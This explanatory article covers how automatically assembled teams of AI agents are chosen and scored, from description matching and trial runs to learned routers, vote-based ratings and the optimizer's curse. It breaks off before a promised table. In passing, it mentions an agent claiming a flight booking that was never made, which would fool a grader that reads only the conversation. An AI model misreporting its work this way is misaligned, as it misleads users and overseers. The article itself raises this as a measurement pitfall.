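# How automatically assembled teams of AI agents are ranked and tested, and where the measurements fail

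## What an automatically assembled team is and which scores it is built from

An automatically assembled team, or collective, is a group of AI agents that a program called the assembler picks from a larger pool to work on one request. The assembler then combines their work. An agent here is a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, with instructions and tools that let it carry out a task in several steps, such as searching the web, opening a file, running code and looking at the result before continuing. Assemblers exist as research prototypes, as commercial services and inside open marketplaces where outside developers list their agents. They choose agents largely by score, so the quality of a team depends on what the scores measure and how well they measure it.

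### One request, from score to team

Suppose a manufacturer asks for a report on the European heat pump market, covering the main suppliers, five years of sales and a forecast. This requires web search, data analysis and writing, and the best agent for one of these tasks may be poor at the others.

The assembler first has to find candidates for each part. *From Intent to Execution* (Athrey, Pishehvar and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Cisco system does this. A language model turns the request into a list of subtasks. For each subtask, the system searches a registry, a catalogue that describes each agent in ordinary language and gives figures for its accuracy, speed and cost. A quick search of the descriptions produces a shortlist, which a language model then ranks.

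Which candidate ranks first depends on the weight given to each criterion. The usual criteria are capability, cost and past performance, according to *Not Birds of a Feather* (2026), and they often conflict. In the Cisco example, a user wants to book a restaurant table and cares about price and speed but not accuracy. One agent books by phone for 10 cents, with an accuracy of 0.70. Another books over the internet for 20 cents, with an accuracy of 0.99. The system picks the phone agent, which saves 10 cents but makes the booking much less reliable. Someone has to set the weights, and a company ordering a market study would want different ones.

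The assembler then combines the chosen agents. In the simplest arrangement, they form a chain in which the search agent passes its sources to the analyst, and the analyst passes its tables to the writer. In another arrangement, a model called the orchestrator divides the task, instructs the other agents and merges their results. An orchestrator that also picks the agents is an assembler too.

The next step is to judge the finished work, which is hard for a market study. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, points out that research can only be judged relative to its task. A market scan and a scientific paper call for different standards, and experts may disagree about whether either is complete. It suggests checking separately whether the sources support the claims, whether the text covers the key facts and whether the sources are authoritative.

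Finally, the verdict changes the scores. In *DART* (2026), a scheme that keeps agents' records on a blockchain, each finished task gives the agent a performance score. This score changes the agent's failure rate and its long-term reputation, a number between 0 and 1, which is used in the next round of assignments. *EvoTeam* (Cao, He and colleagues, 2026) keeps a fuller record of what each agent did and passed on, and uses it to revise the list of candidates, the rules for handing work over and the agents' own skills. If the heat-pump study goes wrong because the analyst misread a table, the next such request may go to a different analyst. If the verdict wrongly blames the writer, the request may go to a different writer.

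### Models, agents and harnesses

Some assemblers, called routers, send each request to a single member of the pool instead of building a team. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) treat a router as a rule that takes a prompt and returns a choice of model, and they derive theirs from users' votes. Routers use the same scores as other assemblers, but in a simpler setting where teamwork cannot affect the result.

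The pool may hold bare models or finished agents. A bare model only takes in text and produces text. To act, it needs a harness, the software that gives it tools and memory, calls it in a loop, carries out its tool calls and decides when the work is over. Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) sums this up as "Agent = Model + Harness". Some developers call all of this software a scaffold, while others use that word only for the instructions and tool descriptions.

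A test of an agent measures the model and its harness together. A weaker model in a good harness can do long tasks more reliably than a stronger model in a poor one, and United Nations University concludes that testing the model alone is not enough. So when a registry gives an agent the test result of the well-known model it runs on, that score does not come from a test of the agent itself.

### Why nobody tries every team

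Pools of agents are now too large for a person to assemble a team by hand, as they could from a dozen familiar agents. Arena (2026), a public site where people vote between anonymous models, listed 427 models on its text leaderboard on 22 November. There are even more agents. *AgentSearchBench* (Wu, Mammadli and colleagues, 2026) gathered 9,759 of them from public platforms such as OpenAI's GPT Store and Google Cloud Marketplace. *Learning to Recommend Multi-Agent Subgraphs from Calling Trees* (Song and Zhao, 2026) counted listings in archived copies of three marketplaces and found rapid growth through 2025. Many of the available agents do much the same job.

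Agents' descriptions are a weak guide to what they can do. Wu and colleagues ran agents on concrete tasks and checked whether thirteen search methods could find the successful ones from their documentation. About 19% of the best method's top twenty agents counted as able to do the task. The true share may be higher, because the researchers tried each task on only about twenty agents from the whole collection.

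There are far more possible teams to search through than single agents. Twenty agents give 20 × 19 × 18 / 6 = 1,140 different teams of three. *Automated Composition of Agents* (Yuan, Pahwa and colleagues, 2025) used a pool of 117 agents in an experiment at Amazon Web Services, which gives about 3.1 billion teams of six. The 9,759 agents of Wu and colleagues give roughly 155 billion teams of three. Trying all of those at one second per team would take nearly five thousand years, and testing different ways to divide the work within each team would take longer still.

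Yuan and colleagues write down what an ideal assembler would do. Let A be the pool, cᵢ the cost of agent i, B the budget, and p(S) the probability that a team S completes the task. The ideal assembler picks

The assembled team S* is the subset S of A with the highest p(S) among those whose members' cᵢ values add up to at most B.

In this formula, p is a property of the whole team and depends partly on how well its members work together. Yuan and colleagues note that components can strengthen or obstruct each other. But nobody knows p for 3.1 billion teams, so their system tests candidate agents individually, which takes at most 117 sets of trials. This assumes that agents that do well alone will also do well together.

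### Three kinds of score

The most familiar kind of score is a result on a fixed test, or benchmark, which gives every candidate the same tasks and states the criteria for success. For programming tasks, the grader can be a program. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent gets a reported problem from an open-source Python project, and its repair is accepted only if the failing checks now pass and the others still do. For the heat-pump analyst, a test might consist of sales tables with known totals.

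Language models give different outputs on different runs, so testers repeat each task and must choose how to summarize the results. Anthropic's engineers calculate that an agent with a 75% success rate will succeed three times in a row in only 0.75³, or about 42%, of cases. It will succeed at least once in three attempts in 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, of cases. Which of the three percentages is the right one to use depends on whether the user can throw away failed attempts.

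The second kind of score records human preference. On Arena, a user types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models side by side and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the names, and only votes cast before this count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Other services ask the user to judge a single answer or agent, either with an approval button under each answer, usually a thumbs up or down, or with a star rating. Song and Zhao say that when several agents look equally suitable, an orchestrator should weigh signals such as ratings, reviews and the provider's reputation.

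An assembler can also test candidates itself. The system of Yuan and colleagues has a language model write short test questions for each skill the task needs. It then runs each candidate on them in a sandbox, a closed test environment, and the language model judges whether the candidate helped. On a pool of more than a hundred agents, this raised the success rate of the resulting teams from 37% to 87%. Part of that gain came from decoys the researchers had added to the pool, which were agents with suitable descriptions but without the tools to do the work. Methods that relied on descriptions often chose these decoys, while trials exposed them immediately. The advantage might be smaller in a pool of mostly competent agents, although Wu and colleagues also found, with real agents, that a few short trial runs substantially improved the ranking. In the Amazon experiments, trials took between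 10 and 30 minutes for each selection, depending on the budget.

### From votes to a rating

Test results are already numbers. Pairwise votes are a heap of separate verdicts, and turning them into a ranking takes some mathematics. Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model for paired comparisons, in which each competitor has one hidden strength θ. The chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

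P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θA − θB)))

If the strengths are equal, the exponential is 1 and the chance is one half. As A's strength rises above B's, the exponential shrinks towards zero and the chance approaches 1. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, write the same formula as exp(θA) / (exp(θA) + exp(θB)).

To fit the Bradley–Terry model, a computer finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely. If there are only two models and A wins 64 votes out of 100, the difference in strength is ln(64/36), or about 0.58. With hundreds of models, the computer fits all the strengths together, so it can compare two models that were never paired through the opponents they share. A tie counts as half a win for each side. The site first used Elo, the chess rating, which changes after every game and gives recent games more weight. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023)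 gives two reasons for switching to Bradley–Terry. Most models stay the same after release, so the order of the votes should not matter, and Bradley–Terry gave much steadier ratings.

The ratings still look like chess ratings, because Arena stretches the strengths to the Elo range, a step that Arena itself calls "purely cosmetic". The tutorial *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reproduces the site's early code, with a base of 10 and a scale of 400. On that scale the formula for two ratings R becomes

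P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(RA − RB)/400))

and one unit of θ equals about 174 points.

| Lead in points | Expected share of votes |
|---|---|
| 5 | 50.7% |
| 26 | 53.7% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

Arena collected 4,700 votes in its first week in 2023, and by 22 November 2026 its text ranking was based on 9.2 million. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with 1,527 points, seven more than the runner-up and 26 more than the model in tenth place. With those leads, it would be expected to win about 51 votes in 100 against the runner-up and 54 in 100 against the tenth-place model. An assembler that always picks the top-ranked model is therefore relying on a small difference in what voters prefer.

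Two properties of the formula limit what an assembler can learn from the scores. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 500 points to every model would change no prediction, and the top-ranked model may only be the best of a weak field. Each model also has a single score, so the formula cannot represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A.

### The score and the thing wanted

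The manufacturer's target is a correct and useful study of the heat-pump market. Test results, votes and trial runs are proxies, or measurable stand-ins, for that target, and they can score good work too low or bad work too high. Anthropic's engineers describe a flight-booking test that Claude Opus 4.5 failed because it found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the test's designers had foreseen. They also warn that an agent may say it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. A grader that reads only the conversation would pass that agent.

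A proxy can also get worse through use. Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes a worse guide to the target once people select by it or optimise for it. Suppose market studies with more citations tend to be better. An assembler that picks search agents by citation count will favour the agents that cite most, whether or not they are careful, and developers who want their agents picked will make them cite more. Citation counts will then rise even if the studies don't improve. Developers have considerable incentive to optimise for model rankings too because, as Fleisig and colleagues observe, a high place affects publicity, funding and eventually revenue.

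Anyone who relies on an assembled team therefore needs to know whether each score is a sound measure of what one agent can do, whether it remains sound once assemblers choose agents by it and developers compete to raise it, and whether scores that agents earned separately help predict how they will perform as a team.

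## How assemblers choose and combine agents

An assembler must estimate what each candidate agent will contribute before it can form a team. It can read the developer's description, run its own trials, learn from results on earlier tasks, or learn from users' votes. These methods differ in the resources they need and in what they can detect. Most rate candidates one at a time, and only a few learn from the whole team's result.

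### Matching descriptions

Reading descriptions takes the least effort, because nobody has to run the agents. In the Cisco system of Athrey and colleagues, a contract between the vendors and the system's users sets the format of the registry, and a language model can write an agent's entry from the vendor's documentation. The system chooses agents using the registry's figures as declared, including any that are false.

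Before any request arrives, a language model writes sample requests for each agent. For an agent that finds flights, it might write a request to fly from New York to San Francisco. The system turns the agent's description and the sample requests into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings, and averages them into one embedding. The samples help because users rarely phrase their requests like technical documentation.

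For each subtask, a quick search (the retriever) compares both wording and embeddings to produce a shortlist of agents. A language model (the re-ranker) then puts the shortlist in order. The system can keep several candidates for a subtask, so another agent can take over if the preferred one is unavailable or has become too slow.

Athrey and colleagues tested the search on ToolE, a dataset with 199 tools and 20,550 queries, each paired with a suitable tool. With the better of two embedding models, the retriever alone put the right tool first for 63% of queries. Adding GPT-4o as a re-ranker raised this to 73%. But the share of queries with the right tool anywhere in the top five fell from 87% to 82%, so re-ranking weakened the list of substitutes. A choice counts as right if it matches the dataset's label, whether or not the tool would have done the job.

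Choosing the best agent for each subtask may still produce a poor team. In the heat-pump study, for example, the search agent might return prose when the analyst can only read tables. To catch such problems, Athrey and colleagues add an optional language model called the critic. Its simpler form receives one subtask and its candidates, while its fuller form receives the whole plan and can check whether each agent's output suits the next agent and whether the choices respect the user's limits on cost and delay. The critic then sends recommended changes to the planner, which divides the request into subtasks. The researchers report that the critic improved the recall of suitable agents. It is the only part of the design that evaluates the team as a whole, and it uses descriptions of the agents, not observations of their work.

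The result is an execution graph, a plan that assigns one or more agents to each step. The system has optimised the fit between texts, adjusted for declared performance.

### Testing before hiring

Yuan and colleagues test agents in trials instead of relying on their declared performance. They treat the choice as a knapsack problem, finding the most valuable team that fits a budget, much as a hiker packs the most valuable load that fits in a bag. Their program, the composer, assigns each agent its own value and fills the budget one agent at a time.

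The composer starts from a description of the kind of work the team will do. A language model turns this into a list of at most six skills, rates the importance of each from 1 to 10 and writes a few test queries per skill. Each query should require exactly one tool call. For example, one query for web research was to find the current population of Tokyo. The composer then searches the pool for the agents whose descriptions best fit each skill and runs those agents on the queries.

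Each trial ends with a verdict of helpful, unhelpful or broken. An agent that reports it cannot do the task counts as unhelpful, while one that tries to call tools it does not have counts as broken, and the composer never tests it again.

The value vᵢ of agent i is the total importance of the skills it helped with and that the team still lacks. Dividing by the agent's cost cᵢ gives its value per dollar, ρᵢ = vᵢ / cᵢ. The composer hires the agent if ρᵢ reaches a threshold Ψ, which depends on z, the fraction of the budget already spent:

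Ψ(z) = (U·e / L)^z · (L / e)

L and U are the lowest and highest values per dollar that the composer expects, and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The threshold rises as the budget is spent because the composer sees candidates one at a time and cannot predict whether a better one will follow. It accepts a modest agent when most of the budget is left, but only a very good one when little remains.

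Suppose the heat-pump study needs web search with importance 8, data analysis with importance 6 and writing with importance 4. Every agent costs $1 and the budget is $3. L is then 1, U is 18, and the threshold starts at 0.37. The composer tests the search agent first and selects it, because its value of 8 per dollar is above the threshold. The threshold rises to 1.35, and the analyst passes with 6. After two dollars are spent, the threshold is 4.92, so the composer rejects a competent writer worth 4 even though it has a dollar left. It would have selected all three if it had tested the writer first, or if it had kept the original order with a budget of $6. The team therefore depends on the order of the trials and the size of the budget, as well as on the agents.

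In the standard knapsack problem, the best selection made with full hindsight is worth at most ln(U/L) + 1 times as much as this rule's selection, or about 3.9 times in the example. This guarantee applies when the total value is the sum of the items' separate values, which may not be true of a team.

The multi-agent experiments covered travel planning and mortgages. A supervisor agent passed parts of the job to the selected agents, and all of them ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The users and tools were simulated. A team succeeded if the record of its conversation met every condition on a prepared list. Each agent cost $1, so a $6 budget allowed up to six agents.

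| How the team was chosen | Success, mortgages | Success, travel |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent in the pool | 7% | 7% |
| Agent with the closest description for each skill | 37% | 23% |
| Best set by description, $3 budget | 67% | 16% |
| Best set by description, $6 budget | 70% | 17% |
| Trials, $3 budget | 40% | 23% |
| Trials, $6 budget | 87% | 40% |

The mortgage result, a rise from 37% to 87%, compares trials with the simplest way of choosing agents from descriptions. The strongest alternative also read only descriptions but looked for the best set of agents within the budget. It reached 70%, 17 percentage points below the trials. On the $3 budget, trials reached only 40%, against 67% for that method. In travel planning, trials were clearly better with $6, but the team still failed in most cases. The results favour testing when the budget is large enough, but they don't show that a team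 of successfully tested agents will always beat one picked from descriptions.

Giving the supervisor the whole pool produced the worst results. The supervisor had trouble choosing among more than a hundred agents, most of which had nothing to do with mortgages or travel. A large pool is useful to the assembler but can be hard for the orchestrator to manage.

Yuan and colleagues also used the composer to choose tools for a single agent. In these trials, matching tools by description failed in a typical way. The retriever matched the skill "Web Browsing" with a tool that fetches the text of a given web page, so the agent could not search the web. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, agents with tools chosen this way answered 24% correctly. With a $30 budget, the composer picked four tools for $12, and an agent with those tools answered 92% correctly. An agent with all 122 tools, priced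 at $398, reached 80%.

Yuan and colleagues mention testing combinations, instead of single candidates, as a possible next step.

### Learning from work done together

*A Dynamic LLM-Powered Agent Network for Task-Oriented Agent Collaboration* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) described an earlier system, DyLAN, that chose team members after observing them collaborate. The candidates were mostly copies of one model with different roles, such as doctor, lawyer, programmer and mathematician. The full group first tried the task over several rounds. In each round, every agent read and rated the previous round's answers.

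DyLAN then works backwards from the last round to find out who contributed. If I(t, j) is the contribution of agent j in round t, and w(i, j) is the rating that j gave to agent i's previous answer, then

I(t−1, i) = Σⱼ I(t, j) · w(i, j)

DyLAN gives an agent more credit for an answer when agents who contributed a lot rate it highly. Suppose the searcher, the analyst and the writer have contributions of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the last round, and they rated the analyst's previous answer at 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. The analyst's contribution in the earlier round is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.47. Adding the 0.3 from the last round gives a total of 0.77. DyLAN keeps the agents with the highest totals, and this smaller team does the actual task. Another language model can drop weak members between rounds, and the team stops early once more than two thirds of its members agree.

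Smaller teams often did better. In a programming test, cutting a team from twelve agents to eight raised the share of correct programs from 76.2% to 82.9% and reduced model calls from 23 to 17 per problem. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, cutting the team from seven agents to four raised accuracy by only one point, to 70.5%, but nearly halved the calls.

Liu and colleagues report their most striking gain in college mathematics, where accuracy rose from 40% to 65%. They used a fifth of the exam's questions, or about twenty in that subject, so the gain amounts to about five more correct answers. The team that achieved it consisted of agents acting as an economist, a lawyer, a programmer and a mathematician. It is hard to say why a lawyer would help with college mathematics, and with so few questions, the choice may be partly due to chance.

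DyLAN scores agents using their opinions of one another, so it needs no answer key and can be used on tasks where nobody knows the right answer in advance. But if several agents share a mistake, they can give each other credit for it.

### Learning from task results

When correct answers are available, an assembler can learn from them instead. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes two commercial systems trained this way. Customers use each system like an ordinary model, but it passes the work to models from other companies, which the report calls workers. Fugu, the faster system, selects one worker for each input, while Fugu-Ultra can divide a request among several.

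Fugu adds a layer, the selection head, to a language model. The selection head turns the model's internal state into one number per worker, and the worker with the highest number can start at once, without waiting for the model to write out a decision. This saves time and leaves few parameters to train.

To train the selection head, Sakana AI collected a large set of questions with answers that a program could check, from mathematics and programming to language understanding. It ran every worker on every question several times and averaged each worker's rewards. If r̄ⱼ is the average of worker j, the share of the choice that worker j should receive on that question is

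p(j) = exp(r̄ⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(r̄ₖ / τ)

This formula is called a softmax. The temperature τ controls how strongly it favours the best worker. For three workers with averages of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, the shares are about 73%, 27% and 0.1% when τ = 0.1, and about 48%, 40% and 12% when τ = 0.5. Training then adjusts Fugu until its choices come close to these shares.

With the softmax, Fugu learns that the second worker is almost as good as the first and the third is not, so confusing the first two does little harm. Labeling the first worker as right and the other two as wrong would be simpler, but it would discard this information.

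Single questions leave out much of what agents do, so a further stage of training uses whole tasks from coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex. These tasks involve editing files, calling tools and reacting to errors over many turns. Fugu chooses a worker at each turn and receives a reward of 1 if the task is complete at the end, or 0 if it is not. Because the reward depends only on the final result, it doesn't distinguish good choices from bad ones at individual turns.

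Sakana AI therefore uses an evolutionary search. The search makes slightly altered copies of Fugu's trainable parameters and runs each copy on the tasks several times. It averages the alterations that led to the best results, giving more weight to the most successful, and starts the next generation from that average. Over many generations, the choices that lead to finished tasks become more common, even though nobody has labelled the individual turns.

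This stage revealed differences between workers that the single questions had hidden. Some proposed good plans but handled tools poorly, while others with lower reasoning scores were more dependable inside a coding harness. Fugu can also learn from a kind of teamwork, in which only one worker acts at a time but the final reward is given for the whole sequence. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, it alternated between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, bringing in Opus at critical points in the debugging.

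### How Fugu-Ultra composes a team

Fugu-Ultra builds on the Conductor, a model trained to write plans for other models (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025, *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*). Each step in a plan has an instruction, the number of the worker that should carry it out, and an access list of the earlier results that worker may read.

In one programming problem, the Conductor assigned one worker to devise an efficient algorithm and another to write the program, with access to the first worker's answer. Each worker has an access list that sets which earlier answers it can read, and these lists determine how the team is organized. Workers with empty lists make independent attempts, a worker that can read all the attempts can merge them, and workers that each read the previous result form a chain. For the heat-pump study, two workers might search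 separately for suppliers while a third compares their results and resolves the differences.

Each plan receives one training reward: 0 if a program cannot read the plan, 0.5 if the plan is readable but its final answer is wrong, and 1 if the answer is correct. For each question, the Conductor writes a group of plans, and training makes plans like those that scored above the group's average more likely and plans like those below it less likely. Suppose four plans score 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Subtracting the average (0.5) and dividing by the standard deviation (0.354) gives adjusted scores of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Workers are not scored individually, so the reward does not show whether a search agent did excellent work in a plan that failed.

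The Conductor was a small model, with 7 billion parameters, trained on only 960 problems. Nielsen and colleagues found that it began with sensible but simple plans and later learned to add planners and checkers. Its workers included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the Conductor scored 87.5%, against 84.8% for the best worker alone. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, it led by about one point. The researchers also trained a version on randomly chosen parts of the pool, so that it could still plan well when a customer excluded some workers.

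For Fugu-Ultra, Sakana AI extended the method to workers that use tools over many turns. This created a problem the company calls orchestration collapse, in which the first worker to act chooses an approach and all the others follow it. To prevent this, each worker sees only its own actions and the results on its access list within a plan. Workers can still read what happened in earlier plans in the same conversation, so they don't have to repeat old searches.

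A second worker can be better placed to notice a mistake than the one that made it, as one of Sakana AI's examples shows. The task was to set up a server for software packages. GPT-5.5 built the server and got a response when it tested it. Claude Opus 4.8 then listed the risks in the work and discovered that the response had come from a different server process, left running by mistake. GPT-5.5 used this information to complete the job.

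Sakana AI compared both systems with three leading models from their pool, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, on eleven benchmarks. Fugu-Ultra beat all three on seven benchmarks, tied with the best of them on one and trailed the best on three. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of long software tasks, it scored 73.7% and Opus scored 69.2%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, it led Opus by only 0.2 points.

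Fugu also beat all three on seven benchmarks. But on SWE-Bench Pro it scored 59.0%, ten points less than Opus, which was in Fugu's own pool. Always choosing Opus would have worked better on those tasks than using the trained selector. The comparison could be biased in either direction, because most of the single models' scores came from the companies that make them, and a company's harness can produce a higher or lower score than Sakana AI's would.

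In one test, Sakana AI gave all the systems the same harness. Each had to improve a small language model's training program through 123 successive experiments, and Sakana AI repeated this three times. Fugu-Ultra's average final error was 0.9774, and the best single model's was 0.9781 (lower is better). Results varied between repetitions by more than this difference. The whole-team reward clearly can produce good teams, but this task provides only weak evidence that they outperform their best member.

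### Learning from votes

Many requests have no answer that a program can check, so an assembler can use users' votes instead. An overall ranking is a crude guide because it averages over everything people ask. According to Frick and colleagues, only 0.6% of the prompts on Chatbot Arena, as Arena was then called, concerned SQL, a language for querying databases. A stable ranking for SQL alone would need 3,000 to 5,000 votes, so the site would have to collect around a million votes in total.

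Prompt-to-Leaderboard predicts a separate ranking for every prompt. Frick and colleagues replaced the part of a language model that produces words with a layer that produces a Bradley–Terry score for each candidate model. They trained it on up to 1.5 million votes comparing 130 models. The usual Bradley–Terry formula then gives the chance that model A beats model B from their scores, θA and θB, which now depend on the prompt. Because the language model was trained on many related prompts, it can estimate a ranking for one that nobody has voted on.

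The researchers also made a version that learns from "both bad" votes by adding an imaginary bad answer with a fixed score of zero. The chance that voters reject both answers is then 1 / (1 + exp(θA) + exp(θB)), where θA and θB are the two models' scores. This chance is one third if both models score 0, and about 6% if both score 2. Unlike an ordinary Bradley–Terry score, a high score in this version suggests that a model's answers are good in themselves.

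To choose a model, the router must weigh quality against cost. Let πₘ be the probability that it picks model m, cₘ the cost of that model and C the highest average cost allowed. Let Rₘ be the share of votes that m would win on this prompt against a chosen mix of opponents. The router then solves

maximise Σₘ πₘRₘ, subject to Σₘ πₘcₘ ≤ C, Σₘ πₘ = 1 and every πₘ ≥ 0

This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. The example below has three models, each equally common as an opponent. A model can meet itself, and then it wins half the votes.

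| Model | Predicted score on this prompt | Cost | Expected share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 1.0 | 10 cents | 61.8% |
| Medium | 0.5 | 4 cents | 50.0% |
| Small | 0.0 | 1 cent | 38.2% |

With a limit of 10 cents, the router always picks Large. With a limit of 7 cents, it can pick Large half the time and Medium half the time, which costs exactly 7 cents on average and wins an expected 55.9% of votes. Picking Large two times in three and Small the rest of the time would also meet the limit, but would win only 53.9%. If Small had the highest score on another prompt, the router would always pick Small and spend 1 cent.

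Frick and colleagues prove that this program also finds the routing that places highest on the leaderboard, because a higher share of votes against the same opponents always corresponds to a higher Bradley–Terry score. The mixture of Large and Medium in the example has the same expected share of votes as a single model with a score of about 0.75. A developer can therefore estimate a router's place before releasing it. The proof assumes that the Bradley–Terry model holds for each prompt, so it fails if preferences are circular.

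In January 2025, the researchers entered four versions of the router on Chatbot Arena, each choosing among 34 models without a cost limit. The best version scored 1389, 25 points more than the strongest single model, Gemini-exp-1206. A 25-point lead corresponds to winning about 54 of every 100 votes against that model. The best version did unexpectedly well, and part of its lead may have been luck, so the fact that all four versions beat Gemini-exp-1206 is better evidence for the method than the size of the lead.

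These routers were both trained and judged on votes, so the result shows only that voters preferred them. Frick and colleagues also ran one check against correct answers. On LiveBench, a set of 1,000 questions in mathematics, programming and other fields, the largest version of the router beat each individual model in a smaller pool. What it learned from preferences therefore also helped somewhat in finding correct answers.

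Arena later turned the idea into a product. In February 2026, it was offering Max, a router for text prompts that was built on more than five million votes and considers both the models' strengths and their response times (Arena, 2026). The basic version reached first place on the overall leaderboard with a score of 1500. A faster version scored 1495 and began its answers more than 16 seconds sooner than the next-best model. By the week of 5 October, the top model on Arena's overall ranking had 1525 points, so Max's first place in February is weak evidence of how it would compare with the models of late 2026.

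Max now also handles images and web development. For questions about images, it sent 62% of prompts to GPT-5.2, and Arena credits the other 38% with a gain of 12 points. Max led the best single model by only 3 points but responded more than 20 seconds sooner. In two categories of image editing, it gave up some quality for speed and came second in strength to a model it could have chosen every time.

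On 12 October 2026, Arena released a version of Max for agent tasks and reported top-level performance at a cost 37% below that of the top models. Arena (2026) ranks agents on these tasks by signals such as how reliably they use tools, whether they complete the task and how well they follow the user's directions, rather than by pairwise votes. It lists the cost per task beside the result. Prices differ widely. In August, the leading model cost $1.78 per task and another of the best-value models cost $0.74.

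None of these routers forms a team. Prompt-to-Leaderboard and Max send work to one model at a time, and no second model checks or completes the answer. Their success shows that knowing which model suits which request is useful, but it provides no evidence about which models would work well together.

### Which designs score the team

Researchers usually measure how well a finished team performs, but the assembler can learn from that result only if it feeds back into how the assembler chooses agents. Of the designs here, only those from Sakana AI feed the result back.

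| Design | Score that guides the choice | Does the team's own result guide the choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent recommender | Fit with the description, plus declared accuracy, speed and cost | No, although a critic can review the whole plan |
| Knapsack composer | Value per dollar in trials of single agents | No |
| DyLAN | Agents' ratings of one another during a joint trial | No, the trial has no score for the group's answer |
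| Fugu | Each worker's average reward, then the outcome of whole tasks | Partly, when several workers take turns on a task |
| Conductor and Fugu-Ultra | Correctness of the plan's final answer | Yes |
| Prompt-to-Leaderboard and Max for text | Votes on the answers of single models | There is no team |

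## Why the top-scoring candidate is usually overrated

A candidate's score on a limited number of tasks depends on both ability and luck, so an assembler that picks the highest score selects for both. The top candidate has usually been luckier than most, so its score tends to overstate its ability, even if the test is fair, the grader makes no mistakes and no developer cheats.

### Twenty equally good agents

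Suppose a pool holds 20 data-analysis agents, each of which truly succeeds on 60% of tasks, and an assembler tests each one on 100 tasks. Few of them will score exactly 60%. The typical size of the error, called the standard error, is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points

Any one agent has about a 4% chance of scoring 69% or more. But with 20 agents, the chance that at least one of them does so is more than half, and the best score averages about 69%. The assembler selects the agent with that score, which overstates the agent's true 60% average by about nine percentage points.

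The more candidates there are, the larger this inflation becomes. The table assumes equally good candidates with independent, normally distributed errors.

| Candidates | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors | Best score in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 64% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 68% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 69% |
| 1,140 | 3.28 | 76% |

The last row is the number of different teams of three that 20 agents can form. If every team also had a true success rate of 60%, and the assembler tested each on 100 tasks, the top-scoring team would appear to succeed 76% of the time.

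The real figure would be lower, because the teams' errors are not independent. Each team shares at least one member with 459 of the other 1,139, and teams that share a member will tend to fail on the same tasks. All the teams also take the same test, so if its 100 tasks happen to be easy, the scores rise together without helping any team stand out. If the errors of every pair of teams had a correlation of 0.5, the excess would be multiplied by √(1 − 0.5), falling from 16 points to about 11, and the best team would score about 71%.

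In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in business decisions, where a company estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate. They showed that the company should expect the chosen option to be worth less than estimated, even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning its errors average out to zero.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that, if scores are unbiased, the top-scoring agent's score is on average at least as high as its true ability. The top scorer scores at least as high as the truly best agent, and its true ability is no greater. The difference between its score and its ability is therefore at least as large as the same difference for the best agent. The best agent's difference averages zero because the scores are unbiased, so the top scorer's must average zero or more.

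### Inflation on real leaderboards

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much the winner's score is inflated on public leaderboards. They drew thousands of random samples from a benchmark's tasks, ranked the entries on each sample, and measured how much higher that sample's winner scored on it than on the whole benchmark. They then scaled the result to the benchmark's full size. Each sample includes every entry's results on the selected tasks, so the method accounts for entries that succeed and fail on the same tasks.

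On SWE-bench Verified, which had 173 entries and 500 tasks, two entries tied for first at 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimate that about 0.9 points of this score was luck. If all 173 entries had been equally good and their errors independent, luck would have added about 5 points. Still, 0.9 points is larger than seven of the 13 increases in the record score during 2025. Xu and colleagues could not clearly separate the top 13 entries from one another. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation of the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

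Inflation can be much larger when a system keeps revising itself on one small test. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had language models rewrite their own instructions over many generations. In each generation, a model wrote four new versions, and the program adopted the best one if it scored higher than the current version. When the program reused the same 16 questions for every choice, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 separate questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. An assembler that revises its own rules after each job, as EvoTeam does, runs the same risk if it judges the changes on a handful of tasks.

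### Correcting the score

The correction is to move each score part of the way back towards the average of the pool:

expected true score = mean + [true variance / (true variance + error variance)] × (score − mean)

The true variance measures how much the agents really differ, and the error variance is the square of the standard error. The fraction in brackets is the share of an agent's lead that the assembler should treat as real. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves that the formula is exact if ability and error are independent and both normally distributed.

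In the example, the mean is 60% and the error variance is 4.9², or about 24. The table shows what to expect from an agent that scored 69%, depending on how much the true success rates in the pool vary.

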